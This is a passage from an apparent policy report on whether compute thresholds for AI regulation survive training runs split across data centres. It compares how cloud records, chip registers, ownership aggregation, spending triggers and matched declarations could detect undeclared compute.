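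The largest of these runs used the least specialised network, the ordinary internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. They trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time. The figure was 82.1% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with a 10-billion-parameter model.

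Each participant sent only one in 64 of its parameter changes and rounded those to two bits, which made the exchange more than 146 times smaller. Lidin and colleagues report connection speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. These figures look too low, because each participant had about two gigabytes to send, and downloading that much from 19 others in 70 seconds takes roughly 4 Gbit/s. Even at that speed, the links were far slower than either limit.

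The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% with nearly twice as much training data. Llama 2 did better on several other tests. The two models were trained on different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the method than Google's controlled comparisons.

The next table compares the sizes of these runs, calculated at six operations per parameter per token, with the US order's model threshold of 10^26 operations. For Decoupled DiLoCo, the table lists the largest run with a published amount of data.

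| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 8,300 |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3,300 |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 210 |

Covenant-72B also used about 80 times less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024. Nobody has published a low-communication run near the frontier, so any estimate of the method's efficiency at that scale is an extrapolation. The results of Charles and colleagues suggest that the penalty shrinks as models grow, which would help a developer who wants to split a run. But their largest model had one-fortieth as many parameters as the model in their simulation. Companies also have little reason to publish how they train their best models,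 so the lack of a published run is only weak evidence that none has taken place.

### What lost efficiency does to each test

Idle time only lengthens a run, while extra operations raise the model's counted total. Based on published results, the 100-day run in the earlier worked example would take about 106 days if it lost time at Covenant-72B's rate, and about 122 days at INTELLECT-1's.

Loss falls very slowly as compute rises, so offsetting a small increase in loss can take a much larger percentage increase in compute. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to conventional training, 10% more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.45%. Offsetting the 0.29% penalty for four copies would therefore take about 6% more compute, and the 1.1% penalty for eight copies about 26% more. In the worked example, the total would rise to 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP with four copies and 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP with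 eight.

The extra operations can push a run over a model-based threshold. A run that needs 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP at one site is just below a threshold of 10^26, but with 6% more operations it reaches about 1.01 × 10^26 and the developer has to report it.

The two-copy models did slightly better than conventional ones, but the gain came from the periodic update rather than the split. A single copy with the same update did equally well at 10 billion parameters. A developer with one site could therefore get the same gain, so the result doesn't show that splitting a run lowers the total compute needed.

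Extra operations and idle time don't change a site's peak capacity, so they affect the result of a facility-based test only if the developer buys more chips to finish on time. In the worked example, each of the two sites would have to grow from 7.2 × 10^19 to about 8.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s to make up for 6% more operations and Covenant-72B's idle time, which would still leave both below the 10^20 threshold. With 26% more operations and INTELLECT-1's idle time, each would need about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and the developer would have to add a third site to keep every site below the threshold. This second case is pessimistic for two sites because the 26% comes from a test with eight copies.

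### Why no speed limit separates the cases

A limit of 300 Gbit/s misses every low-communication run described above. The limit would have to be below about 13 Gbit/s to catch the simulated 405-billion-parameter run with an exchange every 300 steps, and as low as 2 Gbit/s to catch Google's run across four regions.

Data centres use links far faster than 10 Gbit/s for backups, customer traffic and moving files, so a limit at that speed would count almost any two large data centres of one company as one cluster, even if one served a chatbot and the other stored photographs. Google's medium-sized sites at Papillion, Lancaster and Storey County would very probably become one reportable cluster, even if Google never trained a model across them.

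Even the existing limits have this problem, because many companies already connect their sites at more than 300 Gbit/s. The speed of a link determines how much data two sites could exchange, but to find out whether they are exchanging parts of a model, a regulator would have to look at the traffic or the jobs themselves.

The network condition can also fail for the companies where it matters most. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates large companies that train across several of their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the large companies as building linked data centres that each draw about a gigawatt of power. These companies can afford fast links, so the network condition would join their sites, but each site is large enough to be reportable alone. Epoch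 AI also expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split runs to find enough power (*Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*). The condition matters most for a developer with several medium-sized sites, who can escape it by choosing a slower link.

A developer can avoid the test with little delay by using a link of exactly 100 Gbit/s, which is not "over" 100 Gbit/s. In the 400-billion-parameter example, a developer who exchanges every 500 steps over such a link spends 1.3% of the time waiting.

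The same method would also have worked inside one building under Executive Order 14110. An owner with 120,000 H100s there could have divided them into two networks of 60,000, each below the threshold when counting dense 16-bit operations, and trained one model across both over a 100 Gbit/s link.

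## Who can check a total that no single site shows

A model-based threshold covers a training run split across sites, however the sites are connected. But someone has to add up the operations from every site, and the developer may be the only party with all the figures.

### Escaping a definition and escaping detection

In the earlier example of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at two equal sites, the developer would have had to report the model even though the sites' owner did not have to report the sites.

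Each half of that run is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so either site's records would show more than the 10^26 FLOP that triggers a report. A smaller run is harder to notice. Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP evenly between two sites over 100 days, using about 47,000 H100s in total at 40% utilisation. The developer has to report the model, but each site performs only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its records would look the same as if it had trained a smaller model that nobody has to report.

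If a training run falls outside the definition, inspectors can't do anything about it, because they would find nothing unlawful. A definition that covers the run is worth having even when the run is hard to detect, because it gives a regulator grounds to demand records and gives the developer's employees a breach to report.

### What each party can see

The table shows what different parties could learn about the run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The power figure assumes about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling.

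| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of one site | Its own chips, their hours of use, power draw, volume of data leaving the site | Work at the other site |
| Cloud company renting out both sites | Both halves, if the customer uses one identity | For certain, whether both halves trained the same model |
| Cloud company renting out one site | One half, and traffic to somewhere else | What the machines at the other end are doing |
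| Chip seller | How many chips each buyer ordered | Where the chips go after a resale, and what they compute |
| Grid operator | A load of about 33 megawatts at each site | What the electricity is used for |
| Regulator | Whatever the others report or must hand over | Anything outside its powers or its territory |

Cloud companies have the most useful records. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of them and read the privacy policies of others. They found that these companies already record customers' names and payment details, what hardware each customer rents and for how long, power use, and network traffic between machines. Customers can falsify some personal details but can hardly alter the billing records for the hardware. The companies don't normally look at customers' code or data.

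A cloud company can use these records to calculate how much computation a customer could have done, which is an upper limit for any single job. It can't calculate how much went into one model, because a customer with 23,500 H100s for 100 days might have trained one model, trained five small ones or served a chatbot.

To narrow it down, the company has to work out what kind of job it was. Heim and colleagues describe classifiers that identified AI jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt the classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary more, and think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

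When a training run is split across sites, each site has fewer chips, so it looks less like a place where someone is training a leading model. But the sites have to keep exchanging updates, whereas a conventional run sends little data outside its cluster. Cloud companies could notice the extra traffic, because they measure data going in and out of their clusters and sometimes charge for it.

### Checking a total that the developer declares

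Erben and colleagues devote a chapter of their study to checking compute figures. They distinguish developers who declare too little compute from those who don't declare a model at all.

For the first problem, the Commission can already ask providers of general-purpose models for their technical documentation. Providers must generally keep this documentation, which covers training compute, training time and energy use, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP.

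The simplest check is to compare estimates made in different ways. A regulator could ask for one figure based on chips and hours and another based on the model's size and training data, then work out a third from the electricity used. This suits split runs well because the estimate from size and data covers the whole model, however many sites trained it. If a developer leaves a site out of the chip-hours figure, that figure should differ from the one based on size and data.

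The estimates may not differ by enough to reveal an undeclared site. Erben and colleagues say that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and they would treat a gap of more than ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, split equally between two sites, and declares only the 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one of them. The omission puts the model below the EU threshold, but the estimates differ only by a factor of two, which could be an honest discrepancy. Even leaving out four of five equal sites would produce a gap of only five. A factor of ten therefore seems too loose as a warning sign for split runs, and a regulator would do better to ask for the underlying figures whenever the gap exceeds two.

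Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't expose fraud, because the developer supplies the numbers behind all of them. A developer who understates both the hardware and the training data can make the estimates agree. The Commission can now demand a model's weights and count the parameters itself, but it would still depend on the developer's records for the amount of training data.

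A regulator could also roughly estimate training compute from the finished model's test scores, since performance improves fairly predictably with compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that developers declare to be clearly below the threshold. The method needs no records from any site, but it can't easily distinguish a developer who hid half the compute from one who found a way to train with half as much. It therefore seems useful for deciding which developers to question, but too weak to prove anything.

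Cloud companies' records are more independent evidence because they don't come from the developer. A regulator could compare the declared total with the hardware and hours that the developer rented. Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible but warn that developers with enough to gain might split the work across several cloud companies. Each company's records would then be accurate but cover only part of the work, and the regulator would have to know which companies to ask.

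It would also need the power to ask them. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments, especially the United States. That figure counts buildings rather than computing power and may understate the problem for the largest models, since all five large sites listed earlier are in the United States. The study suggests a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud companies for records and gives them to the Commission as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers, but a developer hiding a site could choose not to ask for that site's records.

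The cloud company's check is weakest for some of the developers with the most hardware. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, with no independent cloud company involved, and other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their computing power. Heim and colleagues warn that in these cases developer and supplier have unusually strong reasons to report falsely together, and recommend extra outside scrutiny.

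### Finding a run that nobody declares

If a developer never declares a model, the regulator has no figures to compare. It has to start with those who have enough hardware to train one and work out whether they did.

One way to find them is customer identification, often called "know your customer" after the rules that make banks check who their clients are. A cloud company would have to identify any customer who rents more than a set amount of computing power, and establish who ultimately owns the customer and what the computing is for. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could consult these records when they suspect someone of offering an undeclared model in the EU.

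Ownership matters particularly for a split run, because two subsidiaries of one company could each rent a site from a different cloud company, and their names alone may not show that they are working together. Each cloud company would have to trace its customer to the same parent, and someone would have to compare the results. Heim and colleagues recommend borrowing the more thorough checks that banks make on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. Such checks are more realistic for the few customers who rent very large amounts of compute than for everyone with a cloud account.

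In 2024 the United States proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, but it apparently never completed the rule. Its newest checks serve export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or certain other countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. This is a considerable change, because the Bureau had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The checks could help officials recognise one company behind several customers, but they are meant to find out who is renting the chips and don't produce a total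 for any model.

Another way to check the total is to keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Erben and colleagues would build it partly from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and partly from compulsory reports, like those on clusters under Executive Order 14110. Chip sellers could report large sales to fill in what the owners leave out. As a last resort, regulators could look for undeclared clusters by using satellite images or tracking energy use. Erben and colleagues would reserve these methods for high-risk companies suspected of persistent false reporting.

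A facility register of this kind makes a model-based rule easier to check because it identifies who could have trained a large model. The rule then determines what they must report if they did. Suppose the register shows that a company owns a cluster with a peak capacity of 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. If the company has owned it for a year and declared no model, the regulator has a reason to ask how the cluster has been used. There may be an innocent explanation, such as serving customers, but without the register the regulator wouldn't have known whom to ask.

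This works only if the register includes small enough clusters. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s can reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and their peak capacity is about a 35th of the level in the US order. If the EU copied that level, its register would omit most of the clusters that could train a model above the EU's own threshold. It would also omit both sites in the run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and would omit even a single site holding all 47,000 chips.

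None of these records directly shows that two sites trained one model, but some of the developer's staff will know, because engineers have to coordinate the exchange of updates, deal with failures at each site and combine the results. A whistleblower among them could tell a regulator the total, and the regulator would not need access to any hardware. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether this is enough or employees of AI and cloud companies need more specific protection. It does little for employees in countries where EU law does not apply.

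Chips could provide more direct evidence. Researchers have proposed making chips that log their own activity for regulators to inspect, and tracking where every chip goes. Together, these measures could in principle add up a run's compute across any number of sites and owners. But the technology wasn't ready when Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025, and the system would need cooperation between governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world.

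### Adding up jobs across cloud companies

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for finding split runs in cloud records. It covers developers who run training jobs one after another, run several jobs at once that exchange updates, or disguise training as something else.

Their method rests on five assumptions:

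- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of leading models.
- These companies can record the operations, network speeds and data traffic of each job without reading the customer's code.
- They can verify who their customers are.
- They can report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

Because of the last assumption, the method only has to make evasion slow, not impossible. Seferis and Fist would count it a success if avoiding detection took a developer three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

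The method begins with a cloud company comparing each job against limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, as does any job that the customer declares to be training. A job above only one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a screening level of 10^24. Recording only jobs above 10^26 would miss the smaller pieces that the companies need to add up.

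The method then adds up each customer's jobs. It combines the operations of jobs that follow one another, since each may continue training the model from the one before. It combines jobs that run at the same time only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then combines the sequential and simultaneous jobs, in case a developer has used both. A customer whose total exceeds the legal threshold, or whose combined rate of computing is too high, goes on a list for inspection.

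Suppose each site in the run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP belongs to a different cloud company. Each company sees a job of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the legal threshold but 80 times the screening level, so each reports its job. The central body sees that the two jobs belong to the same customer and exchange a lot of data, so it adds their compute together and sends someone to inspect.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguising the jobs would not help a developer much, because it can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the operations that training needs. This seems right for the limits on operations, and it means that the companies only have to avoid overlooking the large jobs, not classify every job correctly.

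The proposal would produce many false alarms. A laboratory that trains three unrelated models of 4 × 10^25 operations, one after another, would go on the list although none of the models is reportable. The limit on the rate of computing would flag even more customers. To prevent anyone from reaching 10^26 operations in less than three years, the limit would have to be about 10^18 operations per second, which some 2,700 H100s achieve at 40% utilisation. Seferis and Fist expect few enough customers for inspections to be affordable, but that expectation was safer when only a handful of companies rented thousands of chips.

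Splitting a run also weakens the assumption that only a few cloud companies would need to report. Perhaps fewer than ten can host a whole frontier run, but a company with 2,900 spare H100s can do a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. Smaller cloud companies would have to report too, including some in countries whose governments may not want to cooperate. Seferis and Fist regard the politics of sharing records between the United States, the EU and China as the main obstacle.

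They admit that the method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently, because too little data would pass between simultaneous jobs to show that they belong together. Dividing the run into many small jobs would make detection even harder. They think the method is unlikely to fail this way for now, arguing that even a thousandfold cut in communication would leave an easily noticeable amount of data.

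If two sites training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example exchange updates after every ten-second step for 100 days, each sends about 690 petabytes. A thousandth of that is 690 terabytes, which a cloud company could well notice. But Covenant-72B, the model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and made each exchange more than 146 times smaller, a combined reduction of more than 4,000-fold. At that rate, each site in the example would send about 160 terabytes, which might not stand out among a large customer's ordinary traffic. Nobody has published a run that achieves this reduction with a model as large as the one in the example. Still, Seferis and Fist based their confidence partly on experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, and Covenant-72B has more than 70 times as many.

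*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less hopeful about simultaneous jobs. Watching how much data a cluster exchanges, and with which addresses, might reveal a split run, but this would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information. Developers could probably also disguise the regular rhythm of the exchanges, which is one of the signs Seferis and Fist rely on.

Seferis and Fist base their argument on assumptions and report no test on real workloads. They point out that public records of cloud jobs don't represent the training of leading models, so a realistic test would need the cloud companies' help. Without one, nobody knows how many split runs the method would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag. The paper makes a good case that the necessary records exist, but whether "likely feasible" is the right verdict depends mostly on whether the companies and governments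 would share them.

### The dispute over whether thresholds can survive

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the total compute of a training run split across sites probably can't be checked. The article appeared in Hyperdimensional soon after the veto of California's Senate Bill 1047. His main example is customer identification. Checking every cloud customer would be far too burdensome, so any such rule needs a minimum amount of compute. But once the minimum is public, people who want to avoid the check know how small to make each piece of their training run. He doubted that the leading American companies would do this and worried more about other developers.

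Ball also expected the technology to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit. Large companies want to combine data centres in places with limited electricity, universities and startups want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers want to make the most of the chips that export controls leave them. But he didn't know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip, and he doubted that people would ever train leading models on millions of home computers. The participants in Covenant-72B have since shown that separate owners can train one model together, at least at a modest scale.

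His argument is strongest against rules that test each facility or customer account separately, and weaker against a model-based threshold, which a company can't avoid by splitting a run. The government may lose a second source of information, but that matters little if the company intends to obey the law.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the opposing view, drawing on the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that splitting a training run across more sites doesn't mean more companies own those sites. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could together supply the compute for a leading model, and a government can track their chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of compute from them, and a programme for sharing that information could reveal a customer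 who used several providers. The article adds that building the data centres and laying fibre between them would be hard to hide.

The point about fibre is weaker than it was, because Google's run across four regions needed links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which large data centres already have. A site that draws 33 megawatts is also unlikely to attract attention, even if nobody can hide it. The point about ownership is stronger, because slower links don't reduce the number of chips that a run needs. To train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer has to buy or rent about 47,000 H100s, or the equivalent, from someone.

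However, watching a short list of owners works well for a threshold near the frontier but gradually less well as the frontier moves past it, because legal thresholds stay at a fixed number of operations. As chips become faster and cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 FLOP, even if only a dozen can afford the largest runs. At the price mentioned earlier, renting the chips for the run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $110 million, which many more than a dozen companies could afford.

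Transformer qualifies this reply by noting that chips need to exchange updates less often than in pre-training when a model learns through reinforcement learning, which means attempting problems and receiving scores. If developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning, they will find it easier to spread training across smaller and less conspicuous sites. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the outlet that this was highly uncertain. The EU's counting rules already include the compute for the attempts, so it would still count toward the total, but the total would be harder to check.

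*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents the view of a researcher named Mueller as the strongest sceptical position. He regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, which nobody could govern without controlling all the world's networked computers. That would be true of a rule that tried to find every small training job, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP concerns a few very large ones, which for now still need tens of thousands of specialised chips. The same paper warns, however, that outsiders could lose the ability to detect leading training runs within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

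Rahman's 2026 modelling study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that split training leaves a gap in enforcement that determined developers could exploit, and that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections would narrow it.

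## Rules designed to survive a split

The Commerce Department's 2024 draft no longer required a cluster to be in a single data centre, but two sites still counted together only if a fast link joined them. A rule can avoid depending on links by adding up something else, or by setting the threshold so low that even a small site exceeds it. The table lists five designs.

| Design | What is compared with the threshold | Who reports |
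|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | Peak capacity of all the hardware one company owns or controls | The owner |
| Very low cluster level | Peak capacity and memory of each cluster | Whoever holds the cluster |
| Chip register | Number of chips per holder | Makers, sellers and holders |
| Company trigger | A company's yearly spending or revenue | The developer |
| Matched declarations | Training compute of one model, listed site by site | The developer and the site operators |

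### Adding up everything one company owns

Under a common-ownership rule, a company adds up the peak capacity of all its hardware, wherever it is. In the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer that owns both sites has 1.45 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total and has to report, although each site is below the 10^20 threshold. It would still have to report if it divided the chips among ten sites or ten subsidiaries.

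The rule still does not cover the 161-day run at one smaller site, whose owner has only 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It also does not cover a developer that rents its compute, unless "control" includes renting. If two cloud companies supply one site each, both may have to report their own totals, but neither report mentions the developer.

Some companies would have to report even though they don't train any models. For example, a firm with 110 sites of 1,000 H100s each, placed near its users to respond to them quickly, has more than 10^20 FLOP/s in total. Reporting would take the firm little more work than an inventory.

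US banks already apply an aggregation rule to cash. They must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office. According to FFIEC's manual for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must add up smaller transactions made on one business day if it knows they are by or for the same person, counting deposits and withdrawals separately. Under the regulation, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. A bank must therefore file a report if it knows that a customer deposited $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another that afternoon.

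The sum covers only one bank and one day, so a customer could avoid a report by waiting until the next day or using a second bank. A separate rule therefore makes it an offence to divide transactions to avoid a report, which is known as structuring, whatever the amounts and however many banks or days are involved. A bank that suspects structuring must report it.

A compute law could copy both parts by requiring each company to add up its own hardware and forbidding companies to divide hardware or jobs among themselves to avoid a report. The ban would cover independent companies that deliberately keep their shares small, which adding up hardware by owner would miss. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the purpose was to avoid a report, and a developer that trains at two sites can often say that the first site didn't have enough electricity, which may well be true.

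The comparison with banks fails in other ways too:

- A bank reports on its customers, while a company that adds up its own chips reports on itself.
- Cash transactions have a natural period, the business day. Training takes months, and a rule that added up a customer's jobs over months would combine many unrelated ones.
- Banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner.

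According to the FFIEC, a bank presumes that businesses with a common owner are separate and adds up their transactions only if it finds otherwise, for instance because they share staff and an address or pay each other's expenses. Under that presumption, a developer could hold each site through a different subsidiary and have a good case for not adding their compute together. A compute rule should presume that subsidiaries are not independent and leave it to the company to show that one is.

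### Registering almost every cluster

A government could instead keep counting each site separately and lower the threshold until even small sites exceed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an extremely low threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

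The treaty would cover any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which means about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s or 1,280 gigabytes. The capacity limit is about 6,300 times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. Chips count as one networked cluster if any of these conditions is met:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
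- They are "networked to perform workloads together".

The last condition sets no maximum distance between sites and no minimum connection speed. Sites that train one model together are one cluster even if they exchange updates over an ordinary internet connection, so splitting a run can't take it outside the definition. However, to apply this condition, an inspector has to find out what the machines are doing. The low threshold helps because most sites must register whether or not anyone knows they work together.

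The treaty also largely solves the problem of number formats. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 gets the same score for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell Ultra still scores about 1.5 times as high for 4-bit arithmetic as for 16-bit, but that is less than the sixfold difference the choice of format could make under the US order.

The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would not need approval.

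Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit these limits. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A lower threshold would slow unregistered training further, but small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

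Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared, monitored facilities and list their locations, chips and network links. They would update the list at least every 90 days. Like the bank rule, the treaty would forbid structuring, which here means breaking up a cluster to avoid coverage.

In the example, each site has about 73,000 H100s, more than 4,500 times the cluster threshold of 16, and the run is 500 times over the limit above which training is banned. The developer would need more than 9,000 sites to keep each one at 16 H100s or fewer.

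Smaller runs are harder to prevent. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* models training on many clusters, each with less computing capacity than 16 H100s, and finds that together they could exceed the treaty's training limit. This is partly because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a small site can hold a larger model than a limit on computing capacity suggests.

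The study therefore recommends also limiting memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that a developer avoiding registration would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a model at 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. Evasion would likely still be possible, according to the study, but more sites mean more purchases and more staff who might report the project. The treaty's current text includes the memory limit.

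Ordinary research machines with four to eight H100s would stay below the limit, but some with newer chips would exceed it. By the study's figures, each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems has 192 gigabytes of memory and performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. Eight of them exceed both limits, so a university department would have to register a single server with eight such chips. The study predicts little burden on others because it counts all machines of this size as below the limit.

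The cluster level would also have to fall as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, the level would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. They conclude that the treaty must also restrict research into better methods, because consumer computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. A government that only wants reports is unlikely to restrict research, so a level this low makes most sense as part of a ban.

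*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests trying the memory limit first and lowering the cluster threshold only if that fails, because smaller clusters are harder to track and tracking them is more intrusive. It also considers asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but warns that competent adversaries might evade this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates such monitoring as very ineffective.

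### Registering the chips

With a chip register, a government doesn't need to define a cluster. Each holder reports when it acquires, transfers or retires a chip, and the government adds up each holder's chips. Makers and sellers can report the same chips, so the government doesn't have to rely only on the holder's reports.

This is practical because few companies make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the memory that goes with them.

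In the example, the register would show about 146,000 H100s under one owner, no matter how many sites they were spread across. It wouldn't show that the chips had been used to train a model. If the developer rented the chips, the register would list only the cloud companies, so it would have to include large rentals or be used with the cloud companies' records.

A basic register records where the owner says each chip is. One proposed check measures how long the chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a millisecond, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The check could show that chips registered in one city were in another, but probably not which building they were in.

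*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else. These ratings are the study's judgement of a system that doesn't yet exist. Current chips don't support location checks, and owners can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware (built-in software). Low-communication training can also mix types of chip, so a developer could combine registered chips with older, untracked ones.

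The study also argues that chips that communicate quickly only within approved groups would directly block low-communication training. That seems doubtful, because such training is designed to work without fast links.

A register of every AI chip would include many people who could never train a large model. The draft treaty avoids this by registering clusters and requiring only reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips. Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once all the clusters are listed. There is less reason to expect this in a country that adopts a register without the rest of the treaty.

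### Triggers tied to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of models. Dean Ball also doubted that anyone could check the total compute of a split run. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only illustrative.

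Such a trigger doesn't depend on where the machines are or on what counts as one model, so it isn't affected by splitting a run between sites or distilling a large model into a smaller one. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect it to need fewer updates, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

At the earlier estimate of $70 million per 10^26 operations, the chips for the example run would cost about $350 million to rent. A developer that spent another $650 million or more on research would reach the $1 billion level, but a newcomer that did little beyond this run would not be covered. A law could close that gap by also covering any company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, a combination Ball and Ramakrishnan consider.

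California's SB 53 already combines a compute threshold for coverage with a revenue test for the heaviest duties. Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose, because a young company can pay for a very large training run with investors' money before it sells anything.

A company could try to stay below a spending trigger by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with such arrangements, for example by testing whether banks are under common control. They add that evasion would be obvious among so few companies. Their argument is convincing for well-known American developers, but less convincing for a foreign group whose accounts the regulator can't inspect.

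They are more worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to companies far behind the leaders, and admit they have no very good answer. A spending trigger can also cover a company that spends $1 billion on many small models and never trains a large one.

The trigger only determines which companies are covered. A split run will be disclosed only if those companies must also report their training runs.

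### Matching the developer's list against the operators' reports

The last design keeps the model-based threshold and requires the developer to list every site it used. The companies that operate those sites separately report their large jobs, and the regulator compares their reports with the developer's list. None of the laws described earlier requires both.

In the example, the developer declares 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lists two sites, each using 73,000 H100s for 100 days. Each operator reports about 175 million chip-hours for this customer. If the developer leaves out one site, the regulator receives an operator's report that matches no site in the declaration and knows whom to ask.

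The two sides should report chip-hours as well as FLOP. Operators already have chip-hours in their billing records, but they would have to estimate utilisation to calculate FLOP. Comparing chip-hours should therefore reveal a missing site more clearly than comparing compute estimates, which can differ by a factor of two even when both sides report honestly.

The method still works if the run is divided among more sites or cloud companies, as long as every operator reports. But it has the same known gaps as cloud companies' records: developers that operate their own sites, operators in countries without the rule, and customers who rent under several names.

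The operators would have to report jobs well below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest a screening level of 10^24 operations, which a customer using about 1,000 H100s for a month would reach. Many such customers run chatbots and train nothing, so the reports on them would match no declared model. The regulator could let these customers declare that a job wasn't training, but it would have to check some of those declarations.

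The developer's list should also include the compute used to train any weights the developer started from. Otherwise, several independent companies could train one model in turn, and each company's list would match the operators' reports without anyone declaring the total.

### Burden, secrecy and borders

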